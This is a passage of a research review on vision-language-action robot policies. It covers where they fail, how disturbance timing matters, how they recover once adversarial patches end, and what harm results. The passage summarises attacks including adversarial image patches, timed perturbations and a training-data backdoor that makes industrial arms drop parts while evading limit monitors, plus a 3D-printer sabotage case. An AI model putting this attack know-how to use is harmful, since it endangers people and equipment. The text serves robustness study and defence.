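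Real thresholds are less sharp than this, since fingers and objects bend a little. A robot can also sometimes recover after crossing one. In a simulation from *A Quasi-static Model and Simulation Approach for Pushing, Grasping, and Jamming* (2019), a peg catches the corner of a slot only 1% wider than itself, and the gripper turns the peg and inserts it. But a person designed that sequence of movements. A learned policy can recover this way only if it has learned what to do with a caught peg.

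### Where policies fail without an attack

Several benchmarks from 2026 divide tasks into stages and record where each run breaks down. Jülg, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *DuoBench*, measure the share of runs that pass each stage among those that reached it. The overall success rate is the product of these shares:

P(success) = ρ₀ × ρ₁ × … × ρₙ₋₁

The success rates of a task's stages multiply, so a task with five stages that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds in only 77% of runs. One difficult contact can bring the overall success rate close to zero.

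On LIBERO, strong policies get through most stages reliably. *PACE-Bench* (Ly and Le, 2026) ran three VLA models 380 times each from the same starting positions. Success rates were 97.4% for π0.5, 90.8% for UniVLA and 71.1% for OpenVLA. All three failed most often when placing or inserting the object, which accounted for 5 of π0.5's 10 failures, 14 of UniVLA's 35 and 33 of OpenVLA's 110. Grasping came next among the stages that could be identified. OpenVLA also failed 32 times before making proper contact with the object, which π0.5 never did.

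Once a policy had grasped an object, it kept hold of it for at least ten control steps in 98.5% to 99.7% of cases. Ten steps is only half a second at 20 steps per second, but the result suggests that the objects in LIBERO are easy to hold. The benchmark is therefore poorly suited to studying the slipping that *AdvGrasp* produces.

An error may begin before the stage at which the task fails. Ly and Le assign each failure to the first required step that is missing, so a poor grasp that later makes placement impossible counts as a placement failure. They could not classify 14.5% to 25.7% of failures, depending on the model.

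Placement is also the usual point of failure in *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), which used LIBERO-Pro, a harder variant of LIBERO. In 88% of the runs that failed after further training by trial and error, the robot grasped an object and put it down, but the result did not meet the goal. This figure is weak evidence about precision, because the robot may have chosen the wrong place rather than missed the right one.

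Grasping is the larger obstacle when policies have less training or the task is harder. Jülg and colleagues trained three policies to control two arms, using 50 demonstrations per task, and tested them on 11 simulated tasks. In 17 of the 33 combinations of policy and task, the stage with the lowest pass rate required a grasp. Real arms also failed mostly at the beginning, and often completed the later stages once they had a secure grip. *Failing Forward* (2026) analysed 150 failed runs and found that grasping failures were the largest category. Other categories included releasing an object too early and building a stack that stood at first but later became unstable.

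Insertion is much harder still. In the *DuoBench* task that ends with inserting a peg into a hole, at most 4% of the runs that reached insertion completed it. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained each policy on 100 demonstrations and split a simulated peg-in-hole task into three stages.

| Policy | Grasped the peg | Aligned it with the hole | Inserted it |
|---|---|---|---|
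| OpenVLA-OFT | 47% | 19% | 3% |
| π0.5 | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenVLA | 21% | 10% | 0% |
| Octo | 15% | 4% | 0% |

The ranking differs from the one on LIBERO, where π0.5 is among the best policies. Xu and colleagues suspected that its image encoder, which turns camera images into numbers, was losing fine spatial detail. When they replaced only the encoder, the policy grasped the peg in 67% of runs, up from 39%, and aligned it in 32%, up from 0%. Much of the error at contact therefore came from the policy's visual perception rather than its control of the arm.

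If a policy almost never inserts a peg even without an attack, an attack can barely lower its success rate, so a small drop on that task is not evidence of robustness. The stages where a robot tends to fail in normal operation also don't predict where it will fail under attack. The *DRIFT* patch, for instance, stopped π0 long before any delicate contact. A weaker disturbance that shifts the arm by only a few millimetres is more likely to show its effect at the grasp, the hole or the edge of the shelf.

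## Whether the timing of a disturbance decides the outcome

A brief error just before a grasp might ruin a task that would survive the same error at any other moment, because tolerances are tightest near contact. This idea combines the claim that accuracy near contact largely decides whether an undisturbed robot succeeds with the claim that a short disturbance just before a grasp does about as much harm as a long one. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

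### How researchers mark critical intervals

In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict which policies would succeed without running them on a robot. The usual method measures how far a policy's predicted movements differ from those in recorded human demonstrations, using mean squared error (MSE). Averaging this error over a whole run predicts success poorly because most of the run is free movement, where many different paths work equally well.

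They therefore counted only the errors inside critical intervals. A vision-language model watched each recording and marked these intervals according to three rules:

- For a grasp, push or other deliberate contact, the interval starts about 5 cm before contact and ends when the contact is complete.
- For placing, inserting or aligning something, it starts about 10 cm from the target and ends when the object is stable, or has clearly missed.
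- For visibly risky handling, such as moving a fragile object or passing close to an obstacle, it covers only the risky part.

Long free movements and retreats after a finished action do not count. If the person tried the same grasp several times, only the last attempt counts. The model estimates the distances visually, so the 5 cm and 10 cm thresholds are approximate.

Other developers make a similar assumption. *PaceVLA* (2026), a method for speeding up robot arms, uses a model to judge when longer steps would be safe. According to the model's instructions, making fewer corrections does the most harm when the hand closes on an object and when the object is lowered into its final place.

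### How well errors near contact predict success

Huang and colleagues tested their measure on 27 versions of simulated policies, which differed in design, training data and training time. Each version attempted each of 12 tasks 20 times. They used a rank correlation to compare the versions' ranking by error with their ranking by success rate. A value of −1 would mean that versions with smaller errors always had higher success rates, and 0 would mean no relationship.

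The correlation was −0.61 for the old measure, which used errors over the whole run, and −0.87 for the new one. Part of the improvement came from two other changes, blending overlapping action chunks as the robot does and allowing for small differences in tempo. Restricting the old measure to critical intervals, with no other change, moved the correlation to −0.78.

The two measures lead to different choices of policy. Of the 27 versions, the one with the smallest error over the whole run succeeded in only 10.8% of its attempts, while the one with the smallest error on the new measure succeeded in 53.3%, the highest rate.

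Huang and colleagues also shifted the marked intervals earlier or later. The correlation hardly changed for shifts of up to about 40% of an interval's length, but weakened beyond that. Even intervals shifted by their full length had some predictive value. The critical interval therefore has no sharp boundaries, and the approach just before it also helps predict the outcome.

On a real arm, the new measure ranked the policies perfectly in four of eight settings, while the whole-run error did so in one. Each setting compared only four policies, so swapping two adjacent policies in a ranking changes the correlation considerably. For unplugging a charger in new rooms, the correlation had the wrong sign for both measures, at +0.40. Different people recorded the training and test demonstrations for that task, which may explain the result, since a policy can differ from one person's style and still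 work.

*Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), a study of robot hands, also found that the decisive errors occurred near contact. A learned policy's success rate was 31 percentage points lower than that of the expert controller it imitated, and 25 of those points were lost after the hands had brought the object into position for insertion. Small differences in that position did not reliably separate successes from failures, so errors from earlier movements probably do not fully explain these later failures.

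None of these experiments disturbed a robot. A policy that is accurate near contact may be a better policy overall, and an error that predicts failure may have started earlier than the point where it was measured. For example, if the arm drifts during the approach, the error is largest at the grasp.

### Timed attacks in video games

The idea of attacking only at important moments comes from research on video games. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied programs that had learned five Atari games by trial and error. They measured how much each moment mattered by how strongly the program preferred one action over another:

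c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the program chooses action a in situation s. If all actions are about equally likely, c is close to zero and a wrong choice probably does little harm. The attack altered the game's image only when c was high.

In Pong, altering the image had no effect while the ball was far from the paddle, but a similar alteration when the ball was about to arrive made the program move the wrong way and miss. Across the five games, attacking about a quarter of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them.

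This is good evidence that some moments matter more than others in those games, but a quarter of a game is much longer than one brief error. Lin and colleagues also compared attacks at their chosen moments with a constant attack rather than with attacks at an equal number of random moments. A robot's task also differs from Pong because a mug usually stays where it is while the robot tries again, whereas the ball keeps moving.

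*STA* (2026) tests the same idea on simulated cars and includes attacks at random times. Against one driving policy, the timed attack caused collisions in 35.6% of runs with about 24 interventions per run, while the strongest alternative caused them in 16.8% with about 29. Attacks at random times used nearly all of their permitted interventions and did much less harm. But the timed attack also chose which of the car's inputs to disturb, so the difference can't be attributed to timing alone. Against another policy, the timed attack caused collisions in only 18.6% of runs, compared with 32.2% for the alternative.

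Some attacks on robots are selective too, such as *ANNIE* (2025), which alters chosen camera frames instead of every frame.

### Disturbing only the final approach

*SILENT DRIFT* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct support for the second claim. It tests a backdoor in π0 and a smaller model that makes a simulated gripper drift off its path on LIBERO tasks. In the standard setting, the drift began when the gripper came within 15 cm of the object and removed about 93% of each model's normal successes.

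Starting the drift much earlier, or applying it throughout the run, did about as much harm as starting it at 15 cm. Starting it at 5 cm did far less harm because, as Xu and colleagues explain, the gripper reached the object before the drift had become large enough to matter.

This result is compatible with the rule that critical intervals begin about 5 cm before contact, although the two seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues measured how accurate the movements were near contact, while Xu and colleagues varied when the cause of an error began. An error may need to start well before the critical interval to be large inside it.

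The attack also succeeded much more often when the robot executed a chunk of four actions per image than when it took a new image after every action. Longer chunks raised the attack's success rate further, but with diminishing effect. This fits the earlier calculation that a robot cannot correct a new error until its next image.

The paper illustrates the danger with a drift of 1 mm per step, which adds up to 5 cm over a chunk of 50 actions. The 5 cm figure is calculated rather than measured, and the calculation assumes that commands are relative and that all the errors point the same way. The drift setting in the experiments was 30 cm, which is six times that figure and twice the gripper's distance from the object when the drift began. The results therefore don't show that an error of 1 mm per step would be enough to cause a failure.

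Xu and colleagues also call the failures irrevocable, arguing that the gripper is too far away to recover by the time the policy gets a new image. They did not test this by ending the disturbance and letting the policy continue, so some of these failures may have been recoverable. The success rates do not show that the damage was irreversible.

The experiment shows that drift during the approach alone can be enough to cause failure. It varied when the drift began but did not include an equally short drift that ended before the approach, so it cannot show whether the approach is especially sensitive to drift. Testing one brief disturbance at several points in the task comes closer to showing whether timing matters.

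### One brief disturbance at different times

In *Imagining Recovery*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) disturbed simulated robots once per run. They knocked the arm off course, forced the gripper open while it carried an object, moved the target object 12 cm, or tipped it over. Each disturbance came 30%, 55% or 75% of the way through a set period, which was the whole task for a knock, the approach for a moved or tipped object, and the carry for a forced release. In a separate set of tasks, they changed the instruction partway through.

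The table gives the success rates of π0.5 after each disturbance, without any added recovery system.

| Disturbance | At 30% | At 55% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm knocked off course | 35.0% | 29.5% | 46.5% |
| Gripper forced open | 66.0% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Object moved | 51.0% | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| Object tipped over | 30.5% | 25.0% | 28.5% |
| Instruction changed | 59.6% | 19.0% | 28.0% |

The average over the four physical disturbances stays between 41% and 46% regardless of timing, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that timing hardly matters. However, some individual disturbances show opposite trends. Moving the object late did more harm than moving it early for π0.5 and four of the other six models. For all seven models, a late knock to the arm did less harm than an early one, perhaps because the robot had already finished more of the task.

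The effect of changing the instruction varied much more. When the robot was picking up one cube and the instruction switched to another, π0.5 succeeded in 87% of runs after an early switch and in none after a middle or late one. Zhang and colleagues found that the policy often continues with the object it is already handling. But when the robot was stacking cubes and the new instruction was to pick up an unused one, success was 98% after an early switch, zero after a middle one and 99% after a late one, so lateness alone does not explain the pattern. The other two models also did worst after a middle switch.

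In these tests, no disturbance began during the last few centimetres of the gripper's approach. If the gripper came within 6 cm of the target before the scheduled time, the program moved or tipped the object immediately, so that the disturbance always came before contact. The results are good evidence that a brief disturbance well outside the critical interval can make a task fail, but they can't show whether the same disturbance would be worse inside it.

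A brief disturbance can also cause a sudden mistake without pushing the arm off its path. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers froze the simulated arm controlled by MolmoBot, a VLA model, and recorded the model's next commands. The model estimates its stage in the task partly from the arm's motion, and a pause can resemble the change between stages. The model closed the gripper more often than usual after a pause during the reach or grasp, and opened it more often after a pause during placement.

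The timing of the pause therefore affected which mistake followed. Opening early is the more serious mistake because the gripper may drop what it is holding. The researchers measured commands rather than task failures, so it is unclear how often such a mistake would make the task fail.

### Disturbances that last

A long disturbance can ruin a task even if it isn't carefully timed. Wu and colleagues removed their adversarial patch at different times and let the policy continue with clean images. On the Goal suite, the robot could still finish 96.8% of runs if they removed the patch as soon as it began to affect the actions. If they left it on for five more chunks, or two seconds, this fell to 39.3%. In a typical run, the patch took effect at about step 10, well before the robot normally handles an object, and the arm touched almost nothing while the patch was present.

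Similarly, Jo and colleagues found that the longer a faulty joint stayed locked before its release, the less often the robot succeeded. In both experiments, a longer disturbance also meant the policy resumed later in the task. Wu and colleagues accounted for this by checking whether undisturbed runs could still succeed from the same point with the same time left, and all of them did.

The attack in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) also depends on accumulation. Small errors at each step gradually shifted a surgical robot's path in the attacker's chosen direction during suturing and the removal of damaged tissue. In the image attack by Li and colleagues, the part of the action chunk with the largest errors varied between models, so there may be no single moment at which every policy is most vulnerable.

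A strong enough disturbance can also prevent the robot from reaching a critical interval, as the *DRIFT* patch did by making the gripper close far from the bowl.

### When timing matters

The formula for error growth explains most of these results. Suppose something pushes the gripper 3 mm sideways at every step for ten steps, or half a second, and the grasp fails if the gripper is more than 10 mm off centre at contact. The table gives the error at contact for a policy that removes a fifth of its error at each step and for one that makes no corrections. If contact comes before the ten steps end, only the pushes before contact add to the error.

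| When the push begins | Error with correction | Error without correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps before contact | 7.3 mm | 9 mm |
| 5 steps before contact | 10.1 mm | 15 mm |
| 10 steps before contact | 13.4 mm | 30 mm |
| 15 steps before contact | 4.4 mm | 30 mm |
| 30 steps before contact | 0.2 mm | 30 mm |

When the policy can correct errors, the grasp fails only if the push begins between 5 and 11 steps before contact. A later push has too little time to build up an error, and an earlier push leaves the policy enough time to correct the error. Without correction, any push that begins at least 4 steps before contact ruins the grasp.

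If the push never stops, the error in the corrected case levels off at 15 mm, so starting the push early does as much harm as starting it later, provided at least five steps remain before contact. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that every early start did similar harm and a start at 5 cm did much less.

Timing matters most when a disturbance is brief and the policy is good at correcting errors. To cause failure, the disturbance must come too late for the policy to correct, but early enough for the error to exceed the tolerance. Long action chunks widen this window. At 10 cm per second, a one-second chunk covers the last 10 cm, so the policy may compute its whole final approach from a single image.

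The model covers only errors in the arm's position, which a policy can gradually remove. A moved or tipped object does not return to its original position by itself, which may be why the timing of those disturbances made less difference. A single wrong command to open the gripper can also cause irreversible damage without errors building up over time, for example if the gripper is holding a glass over a hard floor.

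## Whether robots recover once the disturbance ends

After an adversarial patch is removed or a jammed joint is freed, the policy has to continue from wherever the disturbance left the arm, in the time that remains. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu and colleagues define the recoverability function Q_π(s, H) as the probability that policy π will finish the task from state s in the remaining H steps.

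### One fallen mug, several answers

Suppose a disturbance makes an arm knock over the mug it was meant to put on a shelf. Each attempt to stand the mug up takes 40 steps, and carrying it to the shelf takes another 60. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

Q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of attempts that fit into H − 60 steps.

| Policy | 90 steps left | 120 steps left | 200 steps left |
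|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned to stand a mug up (p = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Often manages it (p = 0.6) | 0% | 60% | 94% |
| Nearly always manages it (p = 0.9) | 0% | 90% | 99.9% |

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the policy and the time limit. The mug lies in the same place in every case. No policy in the table can finish with 90 steps left, but the best one would have a 90% chance with 100. Extra time doesn't help the policy that never learned to stand a mug up.

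Measured recovery rates also differ widely between policies. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which used a low-cost robot arm, reports how often four policies recovered from their own mistakes without help. The rates were 30.8% for π0.5, 20.5% for Wall-X, 6.5% for ACT (two recoveries in 31 opportunities) and 3.2% for SmolVLA. The policies made different mistakes, so part of the difference may come from how serious those mistakes were.

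### Where the idea comes from

Work on recoverability began in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error. A robot that learns this way must restart the task many times, and a person has to step in whenever it cannot undo what it did. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to return the robot to its starting state. If this reset policy receives a reward of 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, its value function estimates the probability that the robot will get back. When that probability is too low for a proposed action, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over.

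Eysenbach and colleagues treat a state as irreversible once the reset policy has failed to return from it a set number of times. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect, because a different policy might have succeeded. In a small grid world, raising the required value from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78%. In a simulated pushing task, where the robot could knock a puck out of its workspace, their method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training.

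Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the two cases separately. For an action a taken in state s, they write

φ_π,K(s, a) = Pr(policy π returns to s within K steps)

and define φ_K(s, a) as the highest value that any policy can reach. An action is irreversible only if this highest value is zero even with unlimited time.

Their method estimates reversibility by training a network to tell which of two observations came first. A mug is seen whole and then in pieces, never the other way round, so a network can learn that something irreversible happened in between. But if a policy always visits one place before another, the network may wrongly classify the move between them as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using policies whose behaviour varies and changes during training. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for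 judging reversibility over a fixed period and applying the same threshold to every situation.

The recoverability function measures only a robot's chance of finishing its task, not its ability to return to an earlier state. These are different because a task can require an irreversible change, such as cutting a carrot.

### Taking the patch away

Wu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with a digital patch that covered about 5% of each of two camera images. When the patch stayed in view for the whole run, success fell from 91% to 9% on the Long suite and from 94% to 20% on the Goal suite. With a patch of random content, the robot still succeeded in 80% of Long runs and 95% of Goal runs.

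To measure recovery, Wu and colleagues stopped each run at set points, removed the patch and let the same policy continue with the same number of steps left. This requires the simulator to restart from exactly the state it was in. LIBERO's standard snapshot omitted the gripper controller's current command, the latest observation, and some variables that set the position and appearance of fixtures. Leaving out the gripper command alone could change the first action after a restart. They saved these too and checked that an unaltered restart reproduced the original actions, length and result.

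They counted the length of the attack from the moment when the patch began to change the robot's actions clearly more than a random patch would. An attacked run might recover less often just because the patch hides part of the scene, because the errors are large, or because they keep pushing the same way. The experiment had a control for each explanation:

- A random patch of the same size covered the same part of the image.
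- The policy saw clean images, but its actions contained errors of the same average size as in the attack, with a new random direction at each replanning point.
- The policy saw clean images and its actions contained errors of that size, but one random direction applied throughout the run.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot finished the task after the disturbance ended.

| Suite and time since the patch took effect | Attack | One random direction | Changing random directions | Random patch |
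|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, at once | 77.9 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| Long, 1 chunk | 70.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| Long, 2 chunks | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| Long, 5 chunks | 36.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 95.7 |
| Goal, at once | 96.8 | 100 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Goal, 1 chunk | 93.5 | 96.7 | 94.6 | 97.8 |
| Goal, 2 chunks | 75.0 | 92.4 | 95.7 | 96.7 |
| Goal, 5 chunks | 39.3 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

After five chunks (two seconds) of disturbance, the recovery rate on the Long suite was 50.7 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3) for attacked runs than for control runs, which had errors of the same size in one random direction. The gap on the Goal suite was 46.1 points. The attack did more harm than the control on all ten Long tasks and nine of the ten Goal tasks, and the two were equal on the remaining Goal task. These results cover 69 Long runs and 89 Goal runs.

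The original OpenVLA recovered even less often. On the Long suite, it completed about 3% of runs after an attack the length of five chunks, compared with 42.4% after a random patch.

Neither the size of the errors nor their consistency in direction is enough to explain these results. The attack's errors pointed in similar directions from one replanning point to the next, but the control's errors were even more consistent, all pointing in one direction, and did much less harm. That direction was random, however, so it might have lifted the arm slightly or twisted the gripper in a way that hardly affected the task. An optimised patch may push in a direction that affects the task more. Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but adding errors in the attack's average direction to clean runs would test this explanation.

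### What this means for the word "irreversible"

Wu and colleagues found that no object left the workspace and that every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps, so these were mostly grade 1 failures. On the Goal suite, the arm hardly touched anything during the attack, so the objects were probably still where they had started. A simple program could have nearly restored the original task by moving the arm back to its starting position and resetting the time limit.

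The scene may have changed more on the Long suite, where the attacked arm touched it for an average of 8.9 steps, compared with 0.5 in undisturbed runs.

The experiment shows only that the attack lowered Q for a given policy and time limit. A low success rate after an attack ends is not evidence of irreversible damage. To show a grade 2 failure, an experiment would need evidence that no policy could finish the task with that hardware, even with unlimited time. Q does not measure grade 3 failures. If a robot chips a mug and then puts it on the shelf, Q is 1 even though the damage is permanent.

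### The cost of reacting late

Wu and colleagues also trained a small add-on to help OpenVLA-OFT under attack. They collected states from one, two and five chunks after the patch took effect, and trained the add-on to choose the action the original policy would have chosen from a clean image. The patch stayed in view during testing, so the policy had to act correctly despite it.

| Suite | No add-on | Add-on starts after 1 chunk | Add-on starts after 5 chunks |
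|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 7.7% | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| Goal | 21.4% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Waiting four more chunks, or 1.6 seconds, cut successes by more than half. The choice of training method mattered less. Ordinary adversarial training, which pastes patches onto images from demonstrations, gave success rates of 48.7% and 21.8% on the Long suite and 85.7% and 45.2% on the Goal suite, so training on states from attacked runs had no clear advantage. Neither method noticeably reduced success when no patch was present.

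These percentages come from only 26 Long runs and 28 Goal runs. The test was also limited to states from which the original policy could have finished the task without the patch, so the rates would probably be lower across all attacked runs. The test switched on the add-on at a set time, but a robot in actual use would need an alarm to trigger it just as quickly.

All the results in *Beyond Patch Removal* come from one family of digital patches, two simulated suites and two policies with the same underlying model. However, a similar decline with time occurs with faulty joints, where longer faults left the policy less able to finish the task. On a real arm, two seconds of wrong movement could also cause a collision that LIBERO would not count.

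### Mistakes that policies make on their own

Most research on recovery starts from mistakes that policies make without an attack. Liu and colleagues built LIBERO-Recover from 2,178 failures by six policies on ordinary LIBERO tasks, then started policies from the failed states. OpenVLA-OFT normally completes about 97% of LIBERO tasks but completed only about 23% from these states. Its success depended strongly on what the recovery required.

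| What the robot has to do | Example | OpenVLA-OFT's success, lowest to highest suite |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the failed action | Try again to grasp an object that has not moved | 39% to 57% |
| Change the action | Grasp a juice carton that now lies on its side | 12% to 42% |
| Restore the object first | Put a displaced bowl back before continuing | 9% to 25% |
| Restore something else first | Move a bowl that blocks the way to a bottle | 0% to 9% |

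π0 has exactly the same published rates as OpenVLA-OFT in seven of the 16 combinations of suite and difficulty. That is unlikely for two different policies and may be a mistake in the results. The other four models support the overall pattern, though, since they did worst on the hardest kind of recovery in 15 of 16 cases.

The recorded failures suggest that policies often continue with a familiar movement when it no longer fits the scene. In one run, the gripper missed a bowl and then moved to the plate empty. In another, the arm kept reaching for a bottle and hitting the bowl in front of it, which pushed the objects further out of place.

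Such attempts can turn an easy recovery into a hard one. On LIBERO-100, the collection that includes the Long suite, average success was 26.2% when starting from states before the failure and 0.3% from states after it. Liu and colleagues also saved the state of one failed run every 20 steps and restarted the policy from each point. The policy succeeded from both states saved before the failure and from none saved later. This directly measures how Q changes during a run, but in only one example.

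Training on human demonstrations of recovery helped a little. Liu and colleagues added 3,184 of these demonstrations, recorded by four people, to the normal training data. Average recovery success rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for the model GR00T N1.5 and from 23.0% to 25.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. The paper's text gives OpenVLA-OFT's starting average as 20.8%, but its results for the four suites average 23.0%, so the gain was smaller than the paper states.

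The training had almost no effect on ordinary tasks. GR00T's success rate rose from 86.5% to 87.2%, while OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.1% to 96.6%. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve, but GR00T still failed more than one run in eight. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy also has to recognise its own mistakes as they happen, and that training it from states that have already failed may not teach this.

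### Small corrections to the arm's position

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and adds a separate system that helps when the policy gets stuck. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) samples two action chunks from the policy for the same image, using different random numbers. If the chunks differ greatly twice in a row, the system finds a similar moment in a successful demonstration. It then moves the arm one step towards its position in that demonstration, with the movement adjusted to the current scene, and returns control to the policy.

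They tested this on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO that varies things such as the lighting, camera angle and starting position of the arm. Success rose from 49.3% to 58.0% for FastWAM, from 70.0% to 73.7% for π0.5 and from 80.2% to 84.6% for a policy called QwenPI. The largest gains came when the arm started in an unusual position, where QwenPI's success rose from 61.0% to 82.4%.

This is encouraging for the attacked runs on the Goal suite, where the arm was out of place but the objects had hardly moved. But Chen and colleagues did not test RESETTLE under attack. A patch might also make both action chunks wrong in the same way, and then the system would not step in.

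RESETTLE repaired several kinds of physical mistake. It corrected the angle of a gripper that could not grasp a moka pot, helped the robot pick up a bowl it had dropped, and freed a cup stuck at the opening of a microwave. But it failed to free a bowl caught against a drawer, and it could not correct a grasp that had picked up two objects at once. In another failed run, a bowl fell after hitting the drawer, and the system reacted only after the arm had moved on. Timing and the objects' exact positions therefore mattered more than whether the robot had dropped something.

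Two other runs reached the action limit after the system had stepped in. A larger H might have let them succeed, but the experiment did not test this. The system also missed some mistakes, such as putting butter beside the basket or picking up the wrong object, because the policy made them consistently.

On a real Franka arm, the average score over four tasks rose from 66.7% to 78.8% for QwenPI and from 86.3% to 92.9% for another policy, VLAct. Each policy had 20 trials per task and condition, so VLAct's improvement amounts to one or two extra successes on each of the three pass-or-fail tasks.

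### Restoring the scene

A small correction to the arm is not enough when an object blocks the rest of the task. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to do the task and another to restore the scene. A vision-language model monitors the robot and, when something goes wrong, gives the recovery policy an instruction such as "push the stuck ring down". The model then checks whether the scene is ready before the task policy tries again.

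On real two-armed robots performing four tasks, the original task policy succeeded in 23.8% of trials. Further training on successful runs and human demonstrations raised this to 77.5%, and adding the recovery policy raised it to 87.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the further training. The recovery policy added eight successes in 80 trials, six of them in stacking rings and packing a pencil box, where one misplaced object can block all the later steps.

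The recovery policies learned to push down a ring caught on the tip of its peg, put a pencil back in its tray, and stand up a fallen mahjong tile. During data collection, a person took over if no learned skill fitted the failure or if the recovery policy did not restore the scene within 50 seconds. In the tile-drawing task, a person had to take over in seven of eight runs in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth.

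Recova gives the robot much more time than LIBERO-Recover, which stops after 26 seconds. During data collection, each attempt could last three minutes, and a successful recovery started a new attempt with a new time limit. In simulated tests on LIBERO-Pro, a recovery program took over when the task policy stalled or had used up its steps. The combined system succeeded in 78.8% of runs, compared with a published rate of 33.5% for a similar task policy alone. Many runs that a normal test would have counted as failures could evidently still be recovered with more time and a different controller.

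### Objects out of reach

Some recovery systems ask for human help at a defined point. The system in *Imagining Recovery* moves displaced objects back to positions from which the original policy can continue. It checks each placement and retries once. If a grasp fails or an object is out of reach, it reports the problem to a person. A failed grasp may still be a grade 1 failure, because a better policy might grasp the object, but an object that no robot in the cell can reach is a grade 2 failure.

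A robot must detect that it needs help before it can ask for it. *When to Ask for Help* points out that a robot learning on its own may not detect that it has entered an irreversible state, for instance by knocking an important object off a table. It might then keep attempting a task that has become impossible.

Tests of recovery often exclude failures that the robot cannot undo. In the real-robot experiments in *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), researchers displaced the gripper or the target object but always kept the object visible and within reach. LIBERO-Recover is likewise designed to include only failures that some policy could repair. High recovery rates in these tests would therefore not show how often a disturbance knocks a mug off the table or how often the fall breaks it.

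## What these failures do in factories and homes

The same motion error can delay a task by a few seconds or injure someone, depending on what the gripper is holding, who is within reach and how soon anyone notices.

| What is lost | Factory example | Home example | When someone usually notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The arm misses a screw and tries again | The arm misses a mug and tries again | At once, or when the task overruns |
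| The object | A circuit board cracks | A glass breaks | At once, if the damage is visible |
| The machine | The gripper hits a fixture and bends | The arm knocks over a kettle and floods its own joints | At once, or when the arm becomes inaccurate |
| A later user's safety | A badly fitted part fails inside a finished product | Someone drinks from a bottle of cleaner that the robot put among the drinks | Days or months later |
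| A person's health | The arm strikes a technician | The arm spills hot tea on someone | At once |

A grade 1 failure, in which the policy cannot finish in the time left, usually results in lost time. The other losses can all be permanent, which makes them grade 3. Most attack studies count failed tasks, so they are evidence mainly of lost time.

### Dropped parts on two industrial arms

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. The attack was on the policy's training data, so an attacker would have to supply some of the demonstrations but would not need access to the arm or its software. The researchers altered five demonstrations, or one in ten.

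The two tasks were sorting screws into two containers by colour and collecting workshop items on a tray. With the trigger in view, the attack succeeded in nine of ten runs of each task on the FANUC arm, and in all ten sorting runs and eight of ten collecting runs on the xArm. Without the trigger, the same policies completed 37 of 40 runs.

Zhang and colleagues say the attack is meant to send an object to the wrong target or place, but their pictures of both tasks show the arm dropping the object during the lift. They give no results for a policy trained only on clean demonstrations, so it is unclear whether the backdoor caused any of the three failures without the trigger, or whether the trigger object would have disturbed an ordinary policy too.

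The damage from a drop depends on the part. An object that falls 20 cm lands at about 2 metres per second, which doesn't harm a screw but could crack a circuit board. The dropped items in the pictures were a screw and some solder wire, so the drops probably wasted no more than the time needed to pick them up. In a separate test of running speed, the robot completed 31 or 32 task cycles in ten minutes, about one every 19 seconds.

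An arm can drop a part without exceeding any limit on its joints, speed or force, so a monitor that checks only those limits would not stop it. Further training on clean data did little to stop the attack, which still succeeded in three or four of five sorting runs. The robot completed none of the runs.

A program that removed suspicious background objects from the camera image worked better. The robot completed all five runs, although one also counted as a successful attack, perhaps because the arm dropped the screw and then recovered it. On a small computer suited to factory use, the program reduced output from 32 cycles per ten minutes to 29. It protects only against triggers in the background, and the test was very small.

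### A propeller that broke in the air

Unlike a dropped screw, some damage appears only when someone uses the product. The best-known demonstration used a 3D printer rather than a robot arm. In *dr0wned* (2016), Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues took control of a computer connected to a printer and altered the design file for a drone propeller. The printer carried out the altered instructions correctly.

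The altered propeller had a small internal defect that a simple visual inspection would not reveal. In the laboratory, an unaltered propeller ran at more than 15,000 revolutions per minute for over five minutes. One altered version broke after about ten seconds, at 10,457 revolutions per minute. In some tests, the breaking propeller also damaged an intact one.

The researchers then fitted one altered propeller and three normal ones to a drone that sold for about $500. It climbed rapidly three times without trouble. On the fourth climb, after 1 minute and 43 seconds of flight, the propeller broke and the drone fell. The crash destroyed a motor and the camera and cracked the casing.

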